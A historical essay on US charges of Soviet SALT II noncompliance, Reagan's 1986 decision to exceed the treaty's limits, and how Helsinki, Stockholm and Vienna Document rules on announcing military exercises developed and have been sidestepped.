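In March 1987, Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* (1987) listed four violations of the Soviet commitment to SALT II and omitted the earlier 50 percent charge. Omitting it was correct if the START I figures are right and the SS-25 was a new type.

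### Encryption that "impedes verification"

A test missile typically sends telemetry on 40 to 60 channels. Data on acceleration and fuel consumption help an observer calculate throw-weight, which SALT II limited. Other data help show the missile's accuracy, which SALT II did not limit and both countries wanted to keep secret. The treaty banned only encryption that impeded verification, but it did not list the channels that had to stay unencrypted.

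The CIA had wanted a complete ban on encrypting telemetry. The Carter administration decided against one because it would also have restricted American tests and negotiators thought Moscow would never accept it. For several years American delegates were not allowed to mention telemetry, since doing so might reveal what the United States could intercept. A Soviet negotiator eventually brought it up.

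The Soviets made some concessions before the signing. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, accepted an American note stating that the encryption in the two 1978 tests was the kind the treaty should ban. According to the Carter administration, the Soviets also said at the Vienna summit that neither side would encrypt information about parameters the treaty covered. But the two sides had no agreed criteria for deciding when missing telemetry impeded verification, according to a staff report that accompanied the treaty.

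After the Soviet Union increased its encryption of telemetry in about 1981, press figures for the encrypted share ranged from 30 to 98 percent, though the true level was classified. The Soviets answered that none of the encryption impeded verification.

Testing that answer requires knowing what the United States could learn by other means. The encryption impeded verification if radars, ships and aircraft could not measure a missile's throw-weight well enough, and otherwise did not. Only Washington knew whether they could, and it could not prove its case without revealing where its other sensors fell short.

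The Soviets offered to discuss the matter if the United States would say which channels it needed. The administration refused, saying that the Soviets already knew. It had reason to be cautious, because naming a channel would confirm that American analysts could identify it and knew how to use it. Pike and Rich thought this would do little harm for channels that the Soviets were already encrypting. The refusal also meant that nobody outside the government could check the administration's finding.

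The treaty's definition of concealment covered measures taken "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede" verification. The United States therefore had to show only that encryption had hindered verification, not that it had made verification impossible. But it also had to show that the Soviets intended this, and they could say that they were protecting data on accuracy. The SS-25 tests were the best evidence for the charge, because the missile's throw-weight decided whether it was permitted, and officials said that encryption was most extensive in those tests.

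Earle's "subjective view" was that the Soviets increased encryption once the United States made clear that it would not ratify the treaty and would only refrain from undercutting it. If so, they were treating the political commitment as looser than the legal one, although Earle cited no Soviet document.

The grade stayed the same across the three reports, but the dates given for the violations changed. In January 1984 the administration placed the violation of a political commitment after 1981. Its February 1985 directive placed the legal violation before 1981 and the political one "since 1982". Neither of the directive's periods covered 1981, the year in which encryption reportedly rose.

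In December 1985 the administration also accused the Soviets of hiding the link between the SS-25 and its launcher during tests. An agreed understanding attached to the treaty explicitly prohibited this, so the rule was much clearer than the one on encryption. Observers who can't tell which launcher fires which missile don't know which launchers to count. According to the Los Angeles Times, Reagan said the concealment made it harder to judge whether a type of missile met SALT II's requirements. The declassified finding is a single sentence and does not describe what the Soviets did.

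### The SS-16 at Plesetsk

The SS-16 was a three-stage intercontinental missile. Its first two stages formed the basis of the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. American negotiators feared that the Soviets could turn SS-20s into intercontinental missiles by adding the third stage. The Soviet Union therefore agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its third stage or its reentry vehicle.

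The Soviet Union kept the SS-16s it had already built. Pike and Rich estimated that there were between 40 and 200, probably nearer 40, and said they were in a warehouse at the Plesetsk test centre in northern Russia, where the Soviets also kept some mobile launchers. The question was whether the missiles were in storage or ready for use.

Declassified reports on satellite photographs show some of the evidence American analysts had. In one, the CIA noted sheets of camouflage canvas at two mobile-missile facilities at Plesetsk in 1977 and 1979, and concluded that missile vehicles were "probably" there. In another, it described positions that Soviet crews had cleared of snow at Plesetsk. The pattern was common to all three Soviet mobile missiles, but at one site the spacing matched the SS-16's launcher. Censors have removed the comparable measurements for the SS-20 and the SS-25, so readers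 cannot judge how distinctive the match was.

Sightings of vehicles did not settle the matter either. The SS-16 and SS-20 appeared to use the same ground equipment except for the missile canister, according to a CIA report from when the Soviets were testing both. Plesetsk was also one of the two Soviet ranges that SALT II recognised for testing intercontinental missiles, so there were ordinary reasons for launchers, missile transporters and crews to be there.

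Until 1983 American officials publicly doubted that the Soviets had deployed the missile. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official and critic of SALT II, said in 1982 that the claim "goes beyond the evidence available to us". When a senator asked in March 1983 whether mobile SS-16s were deployed at Plesetsk, the Defense Department said it did not believe they were operational there. That spring, photographs showed the Soviets dismantling garages at two of the mobile sites, according to the CIA's *Soviet Mobile Missile Summary 16 March* (1983), which could have meant withdrawal or rebuilding. By the following January the administration had moved to "probable", but it did not explain why in its fact sheet.

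In February 1985 it kept that grade and specified that the grade referred to activities in the four areas historically associated with the SS-16. The December finding is mostly blacked out, but Reagan still wrote "probably" in 1987. In *Further Cheating by Soviets on Arms Control Uncovered*, a Washington Times article about the secret version of the December report, Gertz (1986) wrote that the Soviets were probably removing SS-16s from Plesetsk.

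Pike and Rich thought the evidence was so thin that they could not see why the administration had included the SS-16 charge. They noted that the missile had performed badly and that the Soviets had not tested it since 1975. Their criticism was fair on the published evidence, but the charge may have been true. Russian histories written since the Cold War describe SS-16 regiments on combat duty around Plesetsk from 1976 until the mid-1980s. If these histories are right, the Soviet declaration of June 1979 was also incomplete, because it listed 1,398 launchers for intercontinental missiles and classed them all as fixed.

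### How many launchers and bombers?

In 1979 the Soviet Union had 1,398 launchers for land-based missiles, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. Before it could accuse Moscow of having too many, the administration had to decide whether the Soviet Union had promised to reduce that total to the treaty's ceilings of 2,400 and 2,250 or only to stay at the existing total.

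In the December 1985 directive, the administration "interprets" the promise as including a cap of 2,504 delivery vehicles, the level on the day of signing. It then found that the Soviet Union had exceeded this cap and so violated its political commitment. The treaty contains no such cap. The interpretation is a reasonable reading of a promise not to make things worse, and it was more lenient than a demand for 2,250, but the administration cited no Soviet statement accepting it. The administration's published report, *Soviet noncompliance*, also covered the delivery-vehicle limits.

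Estimates of the excess varied. According to Gertz, the secret report put the Soviet total between 2,522 and 2,544. (He called these warheads, but the comparison with 2,504 shows that he meant launchers and bombers.) Three months before that report, the senators had claimed a far larger excess. The Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* used only the lower ceiling and put the Soviets at least 250 above it, roughly where they had stood in 1979.

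| Count | Total | Above 2,504 | Above 2,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet declaration, June 1979 | 2,504 | 0 | 254 |
| Heritage Foundation, 1985 | At least 2,500 | Not stated | At least 250 |
| Secret report of December 1985, according to Gertz | 2,522–2,544 | 18–40 | 272–294 |
| Senators' letter, September 1985 | At least 2,882 | 378 | 632 |

The senators presented their figures as violations the president had confirmed, and listed the excess over each ceiling as a separate violation. Their other numbers were also high. They cited 200 SS-25 launchers in September 1985, but Weinberger counted 72 deployed missiles in June 1986. They also said that 200 leftover SS-16s were probably deployed, which was the top of the range.

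An excess of 18 to 40 is at most 1.6 percent of the total, and the timing of retirements could account for some of it. Under SALT II, an old launcher or bomber counted until its owner had dismantled it by agreed procedures, and the treaty's schedule for reductions allowed three to six months for the work. A country replacing old missiles with new ones could therefore exceed the cap for a while without meaning to expand its force. The administration disagreed and wrote that the excess was "indicative of a Soviet policy".

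The charges about the Backfire bomber concerned a promise outside the treaty's articles. Two days before the signing, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give this medium-range bomber the ability to strike the United States and would not increase its production. He confirmed that the rate would not exceed 30 a year. In 1985 the Reagan administration, relying on its own estimate of the bomber's range, found that temporary deployments of air force Backfires to Arctic bases were "inconsistent" with the statement. It did not use the word "violation", perhaps because Soviet naval Backfires had used the same bases since 1975, before the promise. Reagan wrote in 1987 that the Soviets had "evidently" built slightly more than 30 a year until 1984.

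### Pressure from both sides in Washington

An interagency committee drafted the findings. Frank Carlucci, who became national security adviser at the end of 1986, told Reagan that the annual reports were always late partly because most of the issues were complex and contentious (Carlucci, in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*). The senators stressed that no agency had recorded a dissent, but some officials objected privately. One called the December 1985 report a "political document" that did not give a balanced picture (The Press, *Arms experts fault report*, 1985), and another thought some of the purported violations might be militarily significant.

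Conservatives in the Senate continued to press Reagan about Soviet violations. In November 1985, shortly before he met Gorbachev in Geneva, *Letter from Steve Symms to the President* (Symms, 1985) alleged two more violations of SALT II. Reagan had also received a harsher report from the General Advisory Committee, an independent panel. He held it for ten months, then sent it to Congress in October 1984 without endorsing it. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and lobbying group, dismissed the panel's findings as "largely stale claims", according to Time's *A report on arms infractions*.

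The administration and its critics also disagreed about how much the breaches mattered. Reagan wrote in the December 1985 directive that all deliberate violations were in a fundamental sense equally important, though he conceded that some had little military significance of their own. He feared these would become precedents if the United States let them pass. Pike and Rich, who looked at the military gain, thought Moscow could get at most a few years' head start on a second missile by exploiting a loophole, since SALT II was due to expire at the end of 1985 anyway.

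## What did the United States do about the SALT II breaches it found?

The Reagan administration published its first SALT II findings in January 1984 but kept to the treaty's limits for the next year and a half. It reconsidered in 1985 because the US Navy was about to send its seventh Trident submarine to sea, with 24 launchers for long-range missiles that carry several warheads each. SALT II allowed each country 1,200 of these launchers, and the United States would go over that limit unless it gave up an older Poseidon submarine, which had 16.

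### The Sam Rayburn

Reagan's advisers discussed five options on 3 June 1985. *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records three broad positions.

Weinberger wanted to stop observing the treaty. He complained that it kept the United States from responding to Soviet breaches with Midgetman, its planned single-warhead missile. He thought the country should follow its own restraint policy after SALT II's term ended in December. William Casey, the CIA director, also preferred independent restraint, because he wanted Moscow to face political consequences.

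Secretary of State George Shultz thought giving up the limits would be a great error. The Soviet Union had open production lines and a mobile missile ready, so it could expand its arsenal faster than the United States could. Outside the government, the Center for Defense Information estimated that without limits the Soviets could add 4,000 more warheads than the Americans by 1990.

Kenneth Adelman, who ran the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, took a middle position. He wanted to keep the policy but make exceptions in response to Soviet breaches. Paul Nitze, Shultz's arms control adviser, pointed out that the only decision due that year concerned one submarine, and that the rest was "a matter of how you fashion the words". General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that keeping or scrapping old submarines would make little difference to the outcome of a war.

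Reagan asked how to respond to the fact that the Soviets had dismantled 755 systems and the Americans 294. Vessey replied that the Soviets were mostly removing much older single-warhead weapons to make room for new ones.

On 10 June 1985, Reagan chose to keep to the SALT II limits. He said he would "go the extra mile" and dismantle a Poseidon submarine to give Moscow time to correct its conduct (Reagan Library, 1985). The Navy turned the submarine, the Sam Rayburn, into a moored training ship.

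Reagan also added conditions for American restraint. In 1982 he had asked only for equal restraint. Now the Soviet Union also had to correct its breaches, reverse its military buildup and actively pursue arms reductions at the Geneva talks. Reagan classed the SS-25 as an irreversible breach because the Soviets had already tested the missile, so they could not fully meet the demand to correct their breaches. He reserved the right to respond to that breach later and mentioned the Midgetman missile as a possible response.

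An American official complained in the Los Angeles Times' *REAGAN*, "The new policy says we're going to get tough—next time." Senator James McClure, a conservative Republican, called it "nutty" to dismantle the submarine. The New Republic's *Why to Comply* (1985) argued the opposite: Reagan could have obtained a one-sided Soviet reduction simply by ratifying the treaty, because the United States was far below SALT II's overall ceiling of 2,250 launchers and bombers and the Soviet Union was above it.

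The Soviet government accused Washington of "crawling" out of SALT II, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Say U.S. Tries to Wreck Arms Accords*. Moscow denied the SS-25 charge and warned that it would not let the Americans decide which obligations to observe. Dobrynin was sharper in private, telling Shultz, "You are putting us on probation and setting yourself up as the Judge," according to *Memorandum From Secretary of State Shultz to President Reagan*. He had a point, since no outside body could rule on whether the Soviets had met Reagan's conditions.

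### What would a proportionate response be?

Reagan had promised "appropriate and proportionate" responses to any breaches that Moscow left uncorrected. In the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 173*, the secret order behind his June statement, he said each response should answer a specific breach, deny the Soviets the benefit of it and, where possible, give them a reason to stop. A response did not have to be the same kind of act as the breach, and he thought tit-for-tat responses "less useful".

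The agencies had trouble finding a fitting response to the breaches. In March 1986 they brought Reagan eight proposals, which the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Meeting of the National Security Planning Group Meeting* list along with the objections to them.

| Proposed response | Would it breach SALT II? | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep two old Poseidon submarines | Yes | Reagan asked why anyone would use something "on its last legs" |
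| Replace 50 single-warhead missiles with 50 three-warhead ones | Yes | Only 100 extra warheads, on top of about 7,000 |
| Encrypt telemetry from future American missile tests | Yes, if it impeded verification | Casey feared losing the moral initiative |
| Expand chemical and biological weapons research | No | Officials could not connect it to the main Soviet breaches |
| Keep Midgetman on schedule | Yes, once tested as a second new type | The programme was already going about as fast as it could |
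| Speed up devices for penetrating missile defences | No | Weinberger thought it too expensive |
| Fit more attack submarines to launch cruise missiles vertically | No | Weinberger thought it too expensive |
| Speed up a new stealthy cruise missile | No | Uncertain cost |

Admiral William Crowe, who had succeeded Vessey, later called the proposals "a wash" that might send signals but would not alter the military balance. The Joint Chiefs wanted Congress to fund their existing weapons plans, which they said took Soviet cheating into account.

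The proposal to encrypt American telemetry was the only one that copied a Soviet breach exactly, and Reagan secretly adopted part of it. In *National Security Decision Directive 227* of May 1986, published by the Office of the Historian, he told the Pentagon to preserve options for encrypting telemetry, except on the Trident D-5 missile. He ordered officials not to mention this in public or to foreign governments. In a public statement the same month, he again condemned the Soviets for encrypting their telemetry.

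### From warning to breach

An eighth Trident submarine was due to begin sea trials on 20 May 1986, and staying within the limits this time meant giving up two Poseidon submarines. In April the cabinet split as before. Weinberger wanted to announce that the United States would no longer observe the treaty, and to put the two Poseidons in dry dock. Shultz agreed that some response was needed but thought breaking the numerical limits would hand Moscow "a propaganda windfall" and upset the allies. Adelman replied that a single breach would settle the matter "once and for all", whereas staying under the limits would mean having the same argument every year. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* of 16 April record these exchanges.

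Casey suggested in the CIA's *DCI Talking Points* (1986), which he prepared for that meeting, that "without tearing up the Treaty" the United States should consider itself free to take any step its security required as long as the Soviets were in violation.

The national security adviser, John Poindexter, proposed a compromise in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. He advised Reagan to scrap the two Poseidon submarines immediately and break the SALT II limit in November, when the United States would have better economic and military reasons for doing so. The submarines had worn-out reactor cores, and the Navy had long planned to retire them. In November, the Air Force would finish fitting its 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles. SALT II counted such bombers together with multiple-warhead missiles, under a joint limit of 1,320, and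 by then the Navy would have no worn-out submarine to give up in exchange.

Moscow formally still had until November to change Reagan's mind, but Gregg and Watson, two aides to Vice President Bush, did not believe it could. They wrote in *Memorandum From the Vice President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Gregg)* that a Soviet return to compliance would be "very difficult, if not impossible", which made the American breach "a foregone conclusion".

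Reagan consulted Congress and the allies in late April. On 27 May he announced that he would in future base American forces on the Soviet threat "and not on standards contained in the SALT structure". He said he was retiring the two submarines because they were not worth refuelling. A White House official told the Los Angeles Times that the treaty was effectively dead (*Reagan Warns Soviets on SALT II Compliance*). Senator Alan Cranston, a Democrat, feared that the decision would invite the Soviets to abandon the treaty too.

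The Standing Consultative Commission held a special session in Geneva in late July at the Soviet Union's request, but the session settled nothing. Poindexter told Reagan in August that the Soviet delegates had said their country was in full compliance and had rejected the president's invitation to a new arrangement of mutual restraint. By then the House of Representatives was trying to pass a law requiring the administration to observe the SALT limits.

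Reagan's advisers met for a last review on 25 November, three hours after Reagan told reporters that Poindexter was resigning over the Iran-Contra affair. Alton Keel, standing in for Poindexter, raised the possibility of retiring two more Poseidon submarines, which would save $150 million in overhauls. Weinberger answered that the Pentagon had not planned for this and could not dismantle them for a year. He also claimed, wrongly according to the note-taker, that they were a different type from the two Reagan had scrapped in the spring.

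Shultz no longer resisted. "SALT is behind us," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting* of that day. He wanted the bomber deployed before NATO ministers met in December, so that the allies would be criticising a decision already taken rather than trying to prevent it.

The United States finished converting the 131st bomber on 28 November 1986. If that aircraft broke the combined limit of 1,320, the country had 130 converted bombers and 1,190 multiple-warhead launchers the day before.

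Early in December the Soviet government said that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and it probably did. The figures that the two countries exchanged for START I show that, as of September 1990, the Soviet Union had 1,200 launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, exactly the SALT II limit. Adding cruise-missile bombers brings the total to 1,299, below the limit of 1,320. The overall Soviet total was 2,500, well above the treaty's ceiling of 2,250 but just under the 2,504 that Moscow had declared in 1979. These figures cover only one date, but a total of exactly 1,200 is unlikely to be a coincidence.

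### Leaving without a legal ground

If SALT II had been in force, the United States would have needed a legal ground to leave it. It could have claimed a serious breach, or used the treaty's withdrawal clause, which required six months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events that had endangered its supreme interests. Reagan did neither. He happened to give about six months' warning, but nothing obliged him to.

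In June 1985 Reagan's attorney general, Edwin Meese, told the National Security Council that since the SALT treaties were "not legally binding", the issue was how to get into "the best propaganda position". Crowe later warned against basing decisions on "legalistic interpretations" of the treaty. The argument that followed was mostly about Congress, NATO and money.

The administration handled the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty differently. That treaty was in force, and Reagan said that a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia clearly violated it. Shultz thought this breach struck people most strongly. Yet in 1986 Reagan stopped observing SALT II and remained in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Leaving the treaty would have taken a formal act, whereas the Air Force only had to finish a bomber for the United States to leave SALT II. This legal difference may not be the whole explanation,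 because the allies and many in Congress also valued the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty more than SALT II.

### The promise that replaced it

At the meeting of 16 April 1986, Reagan asked whether he could "finesse" SALT II by naming a different limit as the American goal. He did so in his statement of 27 May, pledging that the United States would not deploy more strategic delivery vehicles (missile launchers and bombers) than the Soviet Union, or more warheads on strategic ballistic missiles. The secret directive attaches no condition to these pledges, but the public statement, held by the Reagan Library, makes them "assuming no significant change in the threat we face".

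This promise was much looser than the one it replaced. It set no fixed number, so the American ceiling would rise whenever the Soviet total did, and Reagan expected Soviet warheads to increase "very significantly". The United States had fewer delivery vehicles than the Soviet Union and could add some without breaking the promise. The promise also left out the rules on new types of missile and on encryption, and it did not cover the cruise missiles that American bombers were about to carry in larger numbers. In July, Soviet delegates called the promise unfair.

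That autumn officials studied whether to add to the promise, and *Memorandum From Sven Kraemer and Robert Linhard* forwarded the results. The study strongly favoured a unilateral statement over an agreement with Moscow, partly because Washington could change a statement more easily and partly because Congress would be less likely to claim a right to approve it. The officials agreed to say nothing in public about definitions or counting rules. Some thought a unilateral promise needed none, and that intelligence analysts could simply judge from the evidence.

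The CIA's representative pointed out that unless Washington explained how it counted warheads, the Soviet Union could not know how to satisfy the restraints and American analysts would have needless trouble assessing what it did. Both governments knew what a delivery vehicle was, but a missile's warheads can be counted in several ways, for example by the largest number it has released in a test. Soviet encryption of missile tests, a long-standing complaint, also made warheads harder to count.

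According to the START I figures, the United States was keeping the promise in September 1990, with 2,246 delivery vehicles to the Soviet Union's 2,500 and 8,210 ballistic missile warheads to 9,416. But it had never planned a large expansion. Weinberger, who had fought hardest to drop SALT II, preferred this version of the promise to every stricter alternative in the study because it fitted the weapons he already intended to build.

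### SALT II leaves the report

In February 1987 Reagan approved the findings for his next report on Soviet conduct. He wrote in *National Security Decision Directive 260* (Office of the Historian) that "we have put the Interim Agreement and the SALT II Treaty behind us", so the body of the report would not cover Soviet activities under them. (The Interim Agreement was the expired 1972 accord on missile launchers.) He added that the violations mattered as much as ever, and summarised the main ones in the introduction.

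Once the United States had withdrawn from the mutual promise and exceeded the limits itself, neither side had much ground for complaint, and it would have been odd to keep issuing findings. But Soviet conduct before May 1986 took place while the promise still stood, so the later American withdrawal could not make it compliant. The directive retained a finding about a Soviet military exercise in 1981, which also breached a political commitment, so neither age nor legal status explains why the SALT II findings were omitted.

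Reagan also wrote in the directive that the Soviets were deploying "illegal additions" to their missile force, although his own administration classified the deployments as breaches of a political commitment, which did not make the missiles illegal.

### Did the breaches end the commitment?

In the same directive, Reagan officially gave Soviet noncompliance as the "primary reason" for his decision. The terms of the promise support him, since he had said from the start that American restraint depended on Soviet restraint. He had also reported the breaches to Congress three times and given the Soviets another year to correct them. On this view, the United States did not break its promise in November 1986, because the Soviets had already failed to meet its condition. Adelman urged his colleagues not to speak of "violating" SALT II and said the United States had made "a political commitment the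 Soviets were not willing to match".

The timing fits this explanation badly. The administration called Soviet encryption a violation in January 1984 and the SS-25 missile a violation in February 1985, but it kept observing the limits after both findings. The breaches gave it a reason to leave but were not enough to end the commitment. The Soviets also had not broken the limit that the United States chose to exceed. Poindexter told Reagan in April 1986 that they were still dismantling multiple-warhead systems under SALT procedures to make room for new ones, and had exceeded only the limit on total delivery vehicles. Adelman estimated that excess at about two Poseidon submarines' worth of launchers, or 32.

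Staying within the SALT II limits became harder in 1986. Until then the United States could comply by scrapping submarines that were near the end of their lives, but by November it would have had to give up weapons that the services wanted to keep. Crowe told the November meeting that the Navy and the Air Force had both made their plans "with no SALT in mind". Reagan said at the same meeting, "I never liked SALT," but his dislike of the treaty is not enough to explain the decision either, because he had liked it no better in 1982, when he promised not to undercut it.

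The Soviet breaches mattered most as an argument for dropping the SALT II limits. Poindexter thought Congress and the allies would be far harder to win over if Reagan dropped the limits without a strong military reason. The Joint Chiefs had none to offer, so without the violations the administration would have had little to tell either group. Even so, the short press statement that Reagan's staff drafted for 28 November gave the reasons as "overall U.S. military requirements and the threat we face", and did not mention violations. Reagan preferred this statement, as Poindexter's office had recommended, to a four-page text from Weinberger that listed the violations.

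Nitze gave the least flattering account, to a private seminar in June 1986. In the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, he wrote that everyone in the administration had agreed on converting the 131st bomber but disagreed about how to describe it. Reagan could have called it a proportionate response to Soviet breaches, which would have kept the rest of the commitment in place, or the end of SALT II. According to Nitze, Reagan chose the course he thought would best keep the Republican Party united beyond 1988.

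## Can a promise to announce military exercises be broken?

Reagan dropped SALT II from his compliance report in 1987 but kept a finding about another political commitment, the Soviet Union's 1975 promise at Helsinki to tell other countries about large military exercises in advance. The finding concerned Zapad-81, a Soviet exercise held in September 1981.

A promise to announce military exercises is a confidence-building measure. States agree to share information or admit observers so that nobody mistakes an exercise for preparation to attack. The promise does not limit the size of an army or what it may practise.

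### What the states promised at Helsinki

CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* (2016) is a copy of the 1975 text, put online by the US commission that monitors the agreement. In it, the 35 states say they "will notify" one another at least 21 days before manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The notice must include the exercise's name (if it has one), its general purpose, the countries taking part, the type and number of forces, the area and the approximate dates.

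The rest of the chapter is looser. States "may" announce smaller exercises. They invite observers "voluntarily", and the host decides how many can come and on what conditions. A government that moves a large force without calling it an exercise can choose whether to announce the move. The Soviet Union also had to announce exercises only if they took place within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which left out most of European Russia.

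The better reading of the text is that states were free to make the promise but, having made it, were expected to keep it. In the preamble, the states recognised that prior notification "rests upon a voluntary basis", and a government could argue that nobody can violate a voluntary measure. However, the same preamble has each state "accepting the responsibility" to implement it, and the operative sentence uses "will" where the sentences on smaller exercises use "may".

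### The missing details of Zapad-81

The Soviet military exercise Zapad-81 ran from 4 to 12 September 1981 in the western Soviet Union, next to Poland, where the independent trade union Solidarity was holding its first national congress. Western governments had feared for months that Soviet troops would invade Poland.

The Soviet government did announce the exercise. In the January 1984 fact sheet, published by the Reagan Library, the administration called the notice "inadequate" and found that it violated a political commitment, but did not say what was wrong with it. The 1987 directive, published by the Office of the Historian, added that the notice lacked some of the required information. According to Western accounts from the time, the notice gave neither the exercise's name nor the number of troops, which the Soviet press later put at about 100,000.

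If those accounts are right, this was the easiest of the 1984 charges to check, because anyone could compare the Soviet notice with the list in the Final Act. The charge did not depend on estimating a missile's weight or a bomb's yield, and the United States could support it without revealing secret sensors.

The omission mattered even though the exercise was no secret, because the number of troops was probably the most useful item on the list for a government trying to tell a routine exercise from an invasion force. The exercise involved four times as many troops as the notification threshold.

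### Keeping the letter of the promise

In the 1987 directive, Reagan wrote that since 1981 the Soviets had observed the Final Act "in letter, but rarely in spirit". They had announced every exercise they were required to, but had given only the bare minimum of information, generally left smaller exercises unannounced, and invited observers to half of the exercises they announced.

The administration was right not to call any of this a violation. It complained that the Soviets had "failed to make voluntary notifications", but a state does not break a promise by declining to do something optional. The Soviet record on inviting observers was arguably better than the Final Act required, because the Act set no minimum number of invitations. The administration's real complaint was about the Act itself, which allowed a government to comply while telling its neighbours very little.

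The Soviet Union could have stopped encrypting telemetry, but it could not give proper notice of Zapad-81 after the exercise had ended in 1981, so that finding could never be closed. It could only announce later exercises correctly, and by the administration's own account it had done so.

### Better drafting at Stockholm

The states dealt with the weaknesses of the Final Act by writing a stricter text. The US finding did not prompt this effort, as the states had already agreed at a follow-up meeting in Madrid in 1983 that new measures should be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and should cover Europe as far as the Urals. The conference that drafted the measures opened in Stockholm six days before Reagan sent his first compliance report to Congress.

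Inspection was the hardest issue, because the Soviet government had long regarded it as a cover for spying. In late August 1986 Marshal Akhromeyev came to Stockholm and told the conference that the Soviet Union would accept inspections on its territory. The states adopted the Stockholm Document the following month, and it took effect on 1 January 1987.

The 1986 Stockholm Document lowered the threshold for notice to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, as long as the troops formed a division or at least two brigades or regiments. The tank figure mattered because tanks are much easier to count from above than soldiers. The document doubled the notice period to 42 days and required each state to publish a calendar of the coming year's exercises. A host had to invite observers from every participating state once an exercise reached 17,000 troops. The rules also covered large transfers and concentrations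 of troops, which Helsinki had left to each government's discretion.

Any participating state could also demand an inspection if it doubted that another was keeping the rules. The other state had to agree within 24 hours and admit up to four inspectors within 36 hours of the request. They could stay for 48 hours. A state had no right to refuse unless it had already accepted three inspections that year, or one from the same country.

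American officers carried out the first inspection in late August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. Soviet inspectors visited a NATO exercise in Turkey that October. Both visits took place under a political text, before the United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles that December. That treaty gave American inspectors a legal right to enter Soviet missile bases.

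The Stockholm Document was no more legally enforceable than the Final Act, but it made breaches easier to recognise. A government that suspected an unannounced exercise could only ask questions under the Final Act, whereas the Stockholm Document allowed it to request an inspection. Refusing the request would itself be a breach, and other governments would not need intelligence to detect it.

### How the Vienna Document works

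In 1990 the states included the Stockholm rules in a longer text, the Vienna Document, which they have reissued four times. The current version is the *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE grew out of the Helsinki conference and now has 57 participating states. A news item on its website, *Vienna Document 2011*, describes the measures as "politically binding commitments", although it also says they "entered into force", a phrase normally used for treaties.

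| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna Document, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land forces that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Forces that require observers | None; host decides | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
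| Inspections a state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to units |

The thresholds are alternatives, so 250 artillery pieces require notice even if they come with only 5,000 soldiers.

By 15 December each year, every state with forces in the area sends the others data on its military units and major weapons. It also reports on its defence plans and budget, and sends a calendar of notifiable exercises or a statement that it plans none. Other states can check the data by visiting units. Many armies never hold exercises large enough to require notice, so the states decided in 2012 that each would announce at least one major exercise a year, whatever its size.

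Under paragraph 16, a state that is worried about unusual and militarily significant activity by another state's forces outside their normal peacetime locations can ask for an explanation and should get a reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy it, it can call a meeting with the other state, and then a joint session of the OSCE's two main decision-making bodies in Vienna. These bodies can recommend steps but cannot order them. Under paragraph 18, a state can also invite the others to see for themselves.

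Governments used these tools heavily after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, by October of that year 27 states had taken part in 19 inspections and other verification visits in Ukraine, and 11 states had taken part in five such visits in Russia. Inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where the information would have been most valuable.

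### How large exercises stay within the wording

A state doesn't have to give 42 days' notice of a drill if the troops themselves had no advance notice. It only has to inform the other states when the drill starts, and it doesn't have to invite observers unless the drill lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption exists because armies test their readiness by ordering troops out without warning, which they couldn't do if the drill had been announced six weeks earlier. In late February 2014, as Russian soldiers without insignia were taking over Crimea, President Putin ordered a surprise readiness check of about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia.

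The other method is to split the exercise. The thresholds apply to land forces in the same exercise under a single operational command, so a government can describe one large exercise as several smaller ones held at the same time, each under its own commander and below the limit.

Russia and Belarus announced 12,700 troops for their joint exercise Zapad-2017, 300 fewer than the number that would have required them to invite observers from every OSCE state. Before the exercise, Western officials spoke of 70,000 to 100,000. A planner could keep 70,000 troops below the observation threshold by splitting them into at least six separately commanded exercises of no more than 12,999 each. Avoiding notice altogether would take at least eight exercises of no more than 8,999 each.

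The high Western figures do not prove a breach. They were partly forecasts, and some included air, naval and security forces, which do not count towards the limit on land forces. To prove that Russia had exceeded the threshold, another government would have had to show that enough soldiers were commanded by the same headquarters, which is much harder than counting them.

For Zapad-2021, the Russian defence ministry itself said that up to 200,000 people would take part across all the training areas, while the two governments put the number in Belarus at 12,800, again just under the observation threshold of 13,000. Keeping 200,000 troops below that threshold would require 16 separate exercises. Some of the 200,000 presumably served in forces that the Vienna Document does not count, but two announced totals within 300 of the limit are hard to attribute to chance. In its report on 2021, the State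 Department accused Russia of applying the document selectively, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*.

### Belarus and Russia before the invasion of Ukraine

In early 2022 Russia massed troops around Ukraine, some of them in Belarus. The U.S. State Department (2023) described what Russia and Belarus told the other OSCE states at the time, and found that neither had adhered to the Vienna Document.

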